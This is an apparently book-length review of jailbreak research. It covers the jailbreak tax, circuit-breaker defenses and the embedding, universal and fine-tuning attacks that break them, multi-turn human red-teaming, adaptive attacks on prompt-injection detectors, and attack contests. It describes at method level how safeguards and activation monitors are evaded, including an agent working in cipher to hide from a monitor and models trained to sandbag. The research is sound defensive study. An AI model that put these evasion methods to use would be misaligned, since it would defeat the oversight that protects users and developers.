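It is hard to measure directly how much a jailbreak worsens a model's answers. Judging the quality of instructions for a weapon takes an expert, and researchers also need to know how well the same model would have answered without its restrictions. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by getting models to refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and mathematics problems ranging from grade school to competition level. They instructed three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 not to answer questions on the subject, and also fine-tuned the two smaller ones to refuse.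 For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on Anthropic's safety training and reworded the mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking. To check that rewording hadn't made a problem too hard for the model, they also made a version about harmless subjects such as unicorns, and kept only problems whose harmless version the model got right.

They then tried eight jailbreaks and calculated

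tax = (B − J)/B

where B is the share of questions the unrestricted model answers correctly, and J is the share of correct answers among those the jailbroken model gives. If the model normally gets 90% right and the jailbroken one gets 45%, the tax is 50%. Refusals don't count toward J, so a jailbreak that seldom works can still have a low tax.

The largest loss of accuracy was 92%. One attack, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on grade-school problems by 91%. The model normally solved 94% of these problems, but fewer than one in ten of its jailbroken answers were correct. Two attacks of this kind got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, and the jailbreaks tested on that model reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. But some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the prompt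 with examples of a model complying. The size of the tax therefore depends on the attack, and getting past a refusal does not always lead to a high one. The researchers found no clear relation between the tax and how often a jailbreak succeeded, how large the model was or how hard the questions were.

The jailbroken model's wrong answers could look convincing. In one problem about trafficked goods, it gave its full reasoning but arrived at 7 kilograms, when the correct answer was 20.

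In principle, the tax can be converted into a number of extra queries. If a user could recognize a correct answer, and the model's errors were random, he could repeat each question until the model got it right. A tax of T would then multiply the number of queries he needs by 1/(1 − T). At 92% he would need about twelve times as many, at 33% one and a half times as many, and at 8% only slightly more. A novice, however, can't tell which answers are wrong and may act on them. A moderate tax could therefore hinder him more than the multiplier implies, especially in a long procedure where one mistake ruins the result.

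### Does the loss disappear in stronger models?

This loss might serve as another layer of protection. If better classifiers force attackers to use more elaborate disguises, and those disguises make the model less capable, then even a successful jailbreak would do limited harm. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in May 2026, tested this idea with 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty or from professional red-teamers, who had developed them against real safeguards, and 19 of them disguised the text with a cipher. As a stand-in for questions about biological weapons, the researchers used five multiple-choice benchmarks of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mainly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score,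 as a determined attacker would.

The average relative loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when set to think as long as possible before answering. Most of that 7.7% came from a single benchmark on planning DNA cloning experiments, where accuracy fell from 97% to 73%. On the other four benchmarks, the loss was between zero and about 6%. Stronger models seem to lose less mainly because they can read the disguises. In transcripts from three of the models, accuracy rose and fell closely with success at decoding, and Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

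How much a percentage loss matters also depends on how capable the model was before the jailbreak. On every benchmark, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher than Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model, did without a jailbreak. An attacker choosing between them would do better to accept the loss on the stronger model than to use the weaker one without any loss.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release) not rely on jailbreaks making the model meaningfully less capable. One reason is that the average loss is shrinking. Another is that attackers can choose jailbreaks that cause less loss than average. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and some of the complex ciphers that often get through reduce the model's ability by about a third. But an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking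 evaded the classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, with a loss of less than 5% on each of the three protected models. The loss did not grow as the search found inputs that fooled the classifier more thoroughly. Stronger classifiers may still make such an attack harder to find, but on this evidence they don't make the model's answers worse. The researchers say developers should count on some loss only after testing the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

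This conflicts with the earlier finding that larger models lost just as much as smaller ones. Differences in the attacks may explain part of the conflict. Anthropic's team used only jailbreaks that can be applied from a fixed template, which excluded attacks that use a second language model to rewrite the request. Those attacks had produced the heaviest losses in 2025. The models also differed. Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of one generation of Llama, while the Claude models span several releases and one of them had extra reasoning time. Anthropic's results come from a single family of models, and its researchers assume, without testing, that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Still, the company had little to gain from its conclusion, which removes a possible argument for the safety of its own products.

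Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on long tasks than on answering questions. Stronger Claude models tended to lose more on the benchmarks that demanded more reasoning, although the researchers call this pattern suggestive because they used only five benchmarks. In a preliminary test, they gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals. The model worked as an agent that could search the web and delegate subtasks to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the question-and-answer benchmarks. Individual jailbreaks reduced the agent's score by anywhere from under 2% to 76%.

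The 40% figure could be too low or too high. The agent was supposed to work in cipher so that a monitor couldn't read its work, but it slipped back into plain language in a quarter to three quarters of its turns, depending on the cipher. A real monitor would probably have caught it, and an agent that stayed in cipher throughout might have performed even worse. But the researchers had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and an attacker who designed one for agents from the start might lose much less performance.

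## Do circuit breakers survive attackers who can see inside the model?

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in familiar forms but leaves it able to answer them in others. Circuit breakers were an early attempt to target that remaining ability. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to divert their internal representations when they begin to produce harmful content. An attacker might still get past the refusal, but the model should then fail to finish the answer.

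Andy Zou and Matt Fredrikson, who had worked together on the automated text attacks of 2023, developed circuit breakers at the company Gray Swan AI. They started from the fact that a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time. An attacker has to keep the model producing harmful text for the whole answer, so the defense has another chance to stop it at each token.

### How the training works

Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, which researchers call a representation. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Texts with related content tend to produce arrows that point in similar directions. Circuit breakers are based on the assumption that harmful answers have recognizable directions of their own, which stay the same whichever trick produced the answer.

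The training uses a harmful set of machine-written examples of what the model must not produce, and a benign set of ordinary instructional conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, the benign set also includes examples of correct refusals. Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so reading one put it into a refusing state instead of the harmful state that the researchers wanted to alter. They therefore deleted the requests from the harmful set and kept only the answers, so that the model processes a harmful answer as if it had already begun to give one.

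During training, the researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model and run the same text through both copies. Two losses (numbers that training tries to make as small as possible) compare the results. For a harmful text h, the loss is

L_harm = max(0, cos(r₀(h), r(h)))

and for a benign text b it is

L_benign = ‖r₀(b) − r(b)‖

Here r₀ is the representation in the frozen original, r is the representation in the copy under training, cos is the cosine of the angle between them, and ‖ ‖ is the length of their difference. The cosine is 1 when the representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. L_harm therefore pushes the representation of a harmful text away from its original direction until the two are perpendicular, at which point the max stops the push. L_benign keeps the representations of harmless text where they were, so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities.

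The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_harm + α(t/2T) L_benign

where α sets the overall scale. At the start nearly all the weight falls on diverting harmful text. By the last step the two losses count equally. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful representations toward random directions, but found the perpendicular version more stable.

When a model with circuit breakers processes a harmful answer, its later layers no longer receive the representation needed to continue it, and the model usually produces incoherent text. In one test, researchers wrote the opening of a harmful answer and gave it to Llama 3 to continue. The model's representations turned away from their original direction while it was processing the supplied words, before it had written any of its own. On another prompt, Mistral began writing before its representations changed direction.

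Adversarial training uses known attacks and protects a model best against similar ones. Circuit-breaker training needs no examples of attacks, so Zou and colleagues called it "attack-agnostic". But it does need examples of harm, and its protection depends on which harms those examples cover. When they trained separate versions on six categories of harm, each version generally gave the best protection in its own category. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime helped less with the others than training on a broad one such as illegal activities.

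### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. A language model graded the answers and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand. These are some of their attack success rates, in percent:

| Attack | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, adversarial training | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, ordinary | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
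|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Automated text search | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Second model rewrites the request | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

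The average for Llama 3 fell tenfold, so someone using these attacks at random would need about ten times as many tries. The adversarially trained Mistral shows why the researchers wanted a method that didn't depend on known attacks. It was trained against the automated text search and resisted that search slightly better than the version with circuit breakers did, but the rewriting attack still succeeded 60% of the time. The comparison is rough because that model was also fine-tuned differently.

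Circuit breakers only slightly reduced the models' ordinary abilities. On a ten-point test of conversation, Mistral's score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3's from 8.05 to 8.00, while the adversarially trained Mistral scored 6.00. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by half a point at most. But on a sample of real chatbot conversations, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

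The method also seemed to help against image attacks, which had succeeded every time for Carlini and colleagues in 2023. Zou and colleagues used the gradients of a model that accepts images to change each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255. Circuit breakers reduced the share of harmful requests the model complied with by 84%. The researchers described their gains as dramatic but claimed them only for single-turn conversations, which excludes attacks built up over several exchanges. They also tested only existing attacks, none of which targeted the diversion itself.

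### A month later

The figures for the embedding attack are the most surprising in the table. A model first converts each token into a vector, so a person typing can supply only the vectors that correspond to tokens. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can feed it any vectors directly and adjust them gradually by following the gradient, with no limit on how far they move.

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) pointed out that attacks with this much freedom had succeeded every time in other fields. A success rate of 10% or 16% therefore suggested a weak attack, as in Carlini and colleagues' 2023 tests. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the original attack, without tuning any, and it then succeeded on every request against both models that Zou and colleagues had released.

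Two of the changes improved the search and raised the success rates to 57% for Mistral and 52% for Llama 3. The rest of the increase came from sampling 20 answers per request and counting a success if any of them was harmful, which is a reasonable test of an attacker who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Without circuit breakers, the weaker, original attack had succeeded 92% of the time on Mistral and 80% on Llama 3. The defense therefore still seems to have cut success by at least a third at one answer per request, but sampling 20 answers was enough to overcome it.

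Schwinn and Geisler checked the grading by reading 40 of the answers. The grader had wrongly marked one of 20 as harmful and missed three harmful ones among another 20, so grading errors probably didn't inflate the attack's success rate. The result removes the evidence that circuit breakers were unusually strong against this kind of attacker. It doesn't show that they were unusually weak, because the attack also succeeded every time on three models without them.

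### Why the diversion misses some harmful answers

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, used white-box access to look for the point at which circuit breakers fail. Instead of attacking each request separately, they searched for one set of vectors that would work on all of them. The vectors they found got harmful answers from the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 on 95% of the requests in their test set. At that success rate the attack was a universal jailbreak, and anyone with a copy of the same weights could reuse it with almost no extra effort.

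To diagnose the failure, the researchers trained several monitors, small classifiers that read a model's activations and flag harmful content. The monitors worked on plain harmful requests, but many flagged almost nothing under this jailbreak, even though it wasn't designed to fool them. Bailey and colleagues suggest that circuit-breaker training in effect builds a detector of harmful content into the model. The attack finds representations that lead to a harmful answer without triggering the detector, and these "obfuscated activations" also evade separate monitors.

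If they are right, the assumption behind the method is wrong, because a model can reach the same harmful answer through many different representations and the training covers only some of them. Another of their experiments supports this view. An attacker and a defender took turns on ordinary Llama 3, and after each round the defender retrained a monitor on all previous attacks. The monitor always caught the old attacks, but after more than 70 rounds the attacker was still finding new ones. The researchers can't rule out that new attacks would eventually run out, but they saw no clear sign of it. Schechter's method would not have produced a lower bound on cost here.

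In the same study, monitors that read activations throughout the answer still caught the circuit-breaker jailbreak, although their scores fell. The researchers got past these monitors only by deliberately targeting them, and the success rate against the model then stayed above 75%. The better monitors typically caught at least 90% of ordinary text jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless text. When the researchers used text instead of vectors to evade the monitors, they partly succeeded on individual requests but found no universal attack. Evasion could also make the model's work worse, as when the researchers hid the writing of database queries from monitors and the model got more of the queries wrong. This loss of accuracy resembles the jailbreak tax, and it appeared on a task harder than answering a question.

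### Attackers who are limited to text

Circuit breakers held up much better when the attack had to consist of real tokens. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that quickly generates nonsense strings to add to harmful requests. With 200 tries at each request, the program got ordinary Llama 2 to comply with 95 of 100 test requests. After the team added circuit breakers to the same model using the published recipe, which took only 150 training steps, the program succeeded on none of the 100.

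On a larger set of 520 requests, the program broke 10. It found 65 working strings in about 104,000 tries, or roughly one in 1,600. All 65 were for those 10 requests, where about one try in 30 worked. The program had learned from attacks on the undefended model, so it wasn't adaptive, and one trained against circuit breakers might do better. But many of the 520 requests had been in its training data, which would have made them easier to break.

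Adaptive text attacks have narrowed the gap since then. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) argued that the usual automated search optimizes for a poor proxy for a harmful answer, and they replaced its objective with one based on the model's actual answers. On 200 HarmBench requests, this raised the success rate against Llama 3 with circuit breakers from 2% to 23%. The same attack succeeded 73% of the time on ordinary Llama 3, so the defense still cut successes by about two thirds.

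The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 50%, but it applies only to requests for which the researchers had already jailbroken ordinary Llama 3. For these, they could start the search from the ordinary model's harmful answer. The attack also used the defended model's gradients and powerful graphics processors, which an outsider wouldn't have. The same model guided the search and graded the final answers, which may favor the attack. Geisler and colleagues add that the defended model often began to stutter late in its answers. An answer counted as harmful could therefore break off before the part a user needs.

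JBShield, a similar defense, blocks a prompt when the model's representations show signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak. Its inventors reported an attack success rate of zero in some settings, but *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes a white-box text attack that succeeded 46% of the time on average and 53% at best. Derya and Sunar then built their own monitor, which checks representations at several layers and positions rather than at a single point. Their best attack on it, designed with full knowledge of how it worked, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. Dividing computing by success rate, as *TRACE* does, means one success takes as much computing as nearly 190 ordinary runs. However, Derya and Sunar tested their own defense, as did the inventors of many image defenses that were later broken.

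### What the white-box results say about hosted models

Outsiders cannot carry out an embedding attack when a company keeps the weights to itself, because its service accepts text, images or files and converts them to vectors on its own machines. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack an unrealistically strong test for proprietary models, useful mainly as a check on claims of robustness. Zou and colleagues had described it similarly when they reported their low figures.

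A company can still use these results to estimate the minimum effort an outsider would need to break the model, but not the maximum. An attacker with the weights can do everything an outsider can do and more, so a black-box attack takes at least as much effort as the easiest white-box attack. That minimum would be useful if white-box attacks on circuit breakers were difficult, but they take little effort, so the effort an outsider needs could be anything from trivial to prohibitive.

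The pessimists have a stronger argument that the ability to give harmful answers remains in the model. Zou and colleagues wrote of removing the model's "ability to produce harmful outputs", but embedding attacks elicited such outputs too easily for that to be true. The safety of a hosted model with circuit breakers therefore depends on outsiders failing to find an input that works, as it does for any safety-trained model. The white-box results also indicate that someone who stole the weights could get harmful answers from the model.

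Hosted services also don't always limit their customers to typing prompts. Some let a customer write the start of the model's answer, and circuit breakers blocked attacks of this kind well in the original tests. Others let customers set the format of the answer. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak that used such format controls and succeeded at least 94% of the time on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models. The paper reports that the jailbreak remains effective against circuit breakers. Some companies also sell fine-tuning. According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), researchers jailbroke GPT-3.5, a hosted model, by fine-tuning it on as few as 10 examples. A company that relies on a defense inside the model has to consider what each of these controls lets a customer change.

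The evidence favors circuit breakers as one layer among several against an outsider who can only send text. They greatly reduce the success of automated text attacks and take little compute to train. Unlike a separate classifier, they don't slow the model's answers, and a monitor that reads activations can run alongside them. But the tests used single requests on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial ones, and didn't measure how many hours a skilled person would need to find a universal jailbreak.

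### Open models

Attackers normally have full access to a model whose weights anyone can download, but circuit breakers can still stop some of their attacks. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) studied models trained to hide what they know unless the prompt contains a password. Fixing a few internal values at the level they have when the model answers honestly recovered at least 94% of the hidden performance in eleven such models. In a version with circuit breakers, the same kind of edit didn't even restore coherent text. Le, Tan and Williams-King explain that circuit breakers divert the model's internal activity afresh each time it processes text, so later layers undo a fixed repair. The experiment tested hidden knowledge, not compliance with harmful requests, but it shows that full access doesn't make every attack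 work.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can choose a different method, and further training is usually the most effective. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* lists more than a dozen studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of examples restored abilities that earlier training had suppressed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning and embedding attacks on 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses, one of which was the released circuit-breaker model. The team ran 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and attack, then kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth.

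They scored answers from 0 to 1 for how far the model complied and how specific and convincing it was. Under the worst of nine attacks, all 21 models scored above 0.74. The strongest forms of fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged more than 0.8, while the embedding attack had comparatively little effect on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Someone with the weights would therefore probably not choose the embedding attack, which first discredited circuit breakers. A successor to circuit breakers, which adds a technique for separating harmful from harmless representations, scored 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Another defense lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even without an attack it reduced the model's accuracy on the test of general ability from about 45% to 18%.

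Size gave no protection either. In a preliminary test, fine-tuning with 64 harmful examples brought the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 0.93.

Some of the defenses helped against a weak attack, in which the team limited fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful. With tuned settings, one of them reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a business that customizes an open model and doesn't want to damage its safety training by accident. But someone who wants a harmful model can train for longer and on more harmful data. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the tuned defenses left scores of 0.82 or more.

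Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defenses against fine-tuning often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers estimate that even the best withstand only several hundred. Running that many steps is a small job by the standards of model training, and if one person publishes the altered model, everyone else can download it.

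## What did human attackers find that automated tests missed?

Zou and colleagues claimed gains for circuit breakers only in conversations with a single exchange. In August 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that tests models commercially, asked experienced attackers to try the same model over several exchanges. Li, Han and colleagues report in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) that these people got harmful answers to about half of the requests, while six automated attacks combined got them for 8%.

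### Half an hour at a chat window

The team tested four defenses, all built on Llama 3 8B. Three were research models that anyone could download: the circuit-breaker model, a model hardened by latent adversarial training (disturbing its internal activations during training), and DERTA, which trains a model to stop and refuse even partway through an answer. The fourth, Cygnet, was a closed model from Gray Swan AI that also used circuit breaking, and the team accessed it through the company's service.

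Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release. All had university degrees, and a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. They had black-box access through a chat window and couldn't write the start of the model's answer. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same request without seeing each other's work. An answer counted as a success only if the red-teamer, another human reviewer and finally GPT-4o accepted it. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had accepted, so the human success rates are probably a little low.

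These are the results on 240 HarmBench requests:

| Defense | Best single automated attack (%) | Any of six automated attacks (%) | Human red-teamers (%) | Average minutes per successful attack | Estimated minutes per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 | 13.9 | 42 |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 | 17.3 | 27 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 12.6 | 17 |
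| Cygnet | 0 | 0 | 70.4 | 16.5 | 29 |

The automated figures for Cygnet come from its developers' own tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the human one.

The last column roughly estimates the effort per successful attack. The average times cover only the attacks that worked, so the estimate adds half an hour for each request that nobody broke and divides the total by the number of successes. If three people had each spent the full half hour on every failure, the figure for circuit breakers would rise to 98 minutes. Li and colleagues noticed that average times didn't track success rates. Counting the failures explains much of this mismatch, because circuit breakers took the most effort to beat of the four, although a successful attack on them took less time than one on Cygnet.

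An expert needed an hour or two at most to get one harmful answer. But each jailbreak was for a single request, so someone who needed 50 answers and had to start afresh each time would spend about 35 hours, at 42 minutes per answer. The comparison with automated attacks was also unequal. The human attackers had several exchanges, more than one attempt and some control over the randomness of the model's answers, while each automated attack had one exchange and ran with default settings. Li and colleagues say that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more, and that an analysis with equal budgets might come out differently.

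The team also tested machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. In principle, unlearning could refute the forecast that a break always exists. The team applied a published unlearning method to Llama 3 8B and tested the model with 43 questions about biosecurity. The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and couldn't make progress in half an hour, so the team let them work without a time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. The share of questions for which they recovered answers was 26 percentage points higher than for the six automated attacks combined.

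Unlearning therefore hadn't removed everything, but recovering the answers was slow. Human attackers succeeded less often than against any of the four HarmBench defenses, getting answers to at most 22 of the 43 questions. They spent 240 hours in total, or about 11 hours or more per answer, even though the average successful attempt took only 20 minutes. Specialists might have been faster.

Several red-teamers also complained that the defended models refused requests on harmless subjects, and one wrote that, as a user, they wouldn't want any of these models.

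### Why a harmless-looking conversation gets through

More than 91% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks needed more than one exchange. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft examined the circuit-breaker model's internal representations to find out why. They used a known multi-turn attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually builds on the model's replies.

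Circuit-breaker training uses single exchanges, some harmful and some not. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell the two apart from the model's representations, and it was right on 99.9% of the single exchanges it hadn't seen. They then took five conversations that had ended in a harmful answer, kept that answer word for word, and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model received before it.

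When the model received only the last exchange, the classifier usually marked a large share of the answer as harmful. Adding one earlier exchange generally reduced that share sharply. With the full conversation, the representations of the answer were closer to those of the harmless examples than to those of the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same thing, the representations moved back toward the harmful examples. Whether the same words trigger the diversion can therefore depend on the context.

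Dividing the conversation into turns doesn't seem to matter in itself. Pasting the whole conversation into one message produced nearly the same representations, and the attack generally still worked. Turns help an attacker because the model writes most of the innocent context. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, based on five conversations with small models. If it is right, a separate classifier that checks each message alone would probably have the same weakness, while one that reads the whole conversation would at least have the earlier messages to work with.

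### People, turns or extra tries?

The early automated tests may have missed successful attacks largely because they stopped after one exchange, rather than because they lacked human ingenuity. Bullwinkel and colleagues also automated their attack, using one language model to write the messages and another to judge the answers. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful requests, allowing up to ten turns and ten restarts from an earlier point. Against circuit breakers, 54% of the attempts succeeded, close to the share of requests on which Scale AI's red-teamers succeeded. The 54% figure is approximate because the judging model sometimes disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a success.

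A longer conversation also gives the attacker more chances. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time in one. That looks like strong evidence for the power of conversation. Yet five unrelated single attempts, each with a 35% chance, would produce at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ ≈ 0.88

which is slightly higher than the five-turn rate. Repeated attempts at the same request are seldom unrelated, because a hard request stays hard, so the conversation may still have helped. The two percentages can't settle the matter. *MT-JailBench* (2026) makes the general point that when one multi-turn method beats another, the reason may be better prompts, better decisions about when to change course, or simply a larger search budget.

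*MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to a fair test by comparing the first-try success of single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful goals. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and more turns increased their success. The result depends on how good the single-turn prompts were, but it is evidence that the advantage of multi-turn attacks doesn't come only from extra tries.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

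Li and colleagues' red-teamers adapted their attacks by hand. Nasr and colleagues combined human attackers with three kinds of automated attack, and in 2025 reported attack success rates mostly above 90% against 12 defenses. Gradient attacks use the model's internal signals, as in image research. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model tries prompts and is retrained on those that score well. Search attacks keep a pool of candidate prompts, use a language model to vary the promising ones, and repeat.

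Only two of the 12 defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks. The other 10 targeted prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent acts against its user. The problems are related, since both kinds of attacker look for text that overrides a model's training, but they differ in who does the harm and which layers might stop it.

The 12 fall into four groups:

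- Three rely on wording added to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds text optimized to make the model resist jailbreaks.
- Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign change the model by further training.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors.
- Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

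The three defenses that most resemble deployed systems are Model Armor, a commercial Google product, and Protect AI and PromptGuard, ready-made detectors that a business could install. The rest were mainly research prototypes or published techniques, although Gray Swan had used circuit breaking in its own Cygnet model.

Against the two jailbreak defenses, RPO and circuit breakers, reinforcement learning attacks succeeded on 98% and 100% of HarmBench requests, respectively. Geisler and colleagues had reached only 23% against circuit breakers with an improved text search. But the attacking model was helped considerably by having no safety training and by a score that used the probabilities the defended model assigned to a harmful text. Chat users normally can't see those probabilities. A single round of reinforcement learning took 160 queries per request, in 32 sessions of five attempts.

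Nasr and colleagues recorded effort more fully for search attacks on prompt-injection defenses. The search could use up to 800 queries in each scenario. The table gives the median number of queries in the scenarios where it succeeded, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: success (%) | Queries | Tasks completed (%) | GPT-5 Mini: success (%) | Queries | Tasks completed (%) |
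|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 13 | 74 | 75 | 58 | 72 |
| Spotlighting | 99 | 14 | 75 | 47 | 73.5 | 76 |
| PromptGuard | 94 | 21 | 72 | 75 | 45 | 77 |
| Model Armor | 90 | 22 | 59 | 56 | 76 | 61 |
| MELON | 89 | 20 | 58 | 71 | 110 | 66 |
| PIGuard | 71 | 46 | 39 | 49 | 82 | 54 |

The added defenses provided little protection. Model Armor raised the median number of queries on Gemini from 13 to 22, but the agent completed a fifth fewer tasks. PIGuard raised the median the most, to 46, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Changing the model made a bigger difference than adding any of the defenses. Without a defense, GPT-5 Mini took more than four times as many queries as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no comparable loss of usefulness.

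Keeping MELON's design secret also provided limited protection. The search beat the defense 76% of the time on a Llama model without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with that information.

Nasr and colleagues say they weren't studying how hard each defense is to break. They compare defenses with cryptography, where a break can require more computation than anyone has, and don't regard a defense as truly secure if a GPU cluster can break it in a day. Someone measuring how much computing an attack requires would report that day as the result. The researchers grant that detectors can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers and are useful as part of a broader defense.

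### Contests with prize money

In image research, a simple program finds adversarial examples far better than a person can. Nasr and colleagues argue that attacking language models is more like ordinary computer security, where skilled people still find the best attacks. One reason is that the standard automated text search takes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce one short string, while the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues published average about five user messages each.

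Nasr and colleagues tested human attackers in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 prompt-injection challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants defeated every challenge, so the organizers paid an average of $500 per challenge. That average is a price in Schechter's sense, but the true cost was probably higher because most contestants won nothing for their time.

People and the search program both attacked 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This compares a group of people with a single run of the program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

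The success rate per submission was often very low, even in challenges that someone eventually beat. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON reduced the rate from 11.1% to 0.4%. Yet in 17 of the 30 pairings of a model and a defense for which the team published such rates, the defended system had a higher rate than the undefended one. This is probably because people of different skill attempted different challenges, or improved with practice, rather than because so many defenses help the attacker. Per-submission rates from an open contest are therefore probably a poor way to rank defenses.

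*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a larger Gray Swan contest with newer models, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, and broke every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, and has added a bounty for attacks on production agent software, a more realistic target.

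### Conversations with frontier models

None of this shows whether commercial chatbots still have the weakness that Scale AI's red-teamers found in small models. Cisco, the network equipment company, published the broadest recent test in May 2026. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tried 2,006 single prompts on each of 15 closed models, and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. For most models, attacks succeeded more often when they could continue over several turns:

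| Model | Single-turn success (%) | Multi-turn success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |

About one in 46 prompts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with one in 9 multi-turn attacks, though each multi-turn attack may take more work. An 88% success rate means that almost anyone with a copy of the attacks would succeed quickly, whereas the contests' 100% means that somebody in a large, motivated crowd would succeed eventually.

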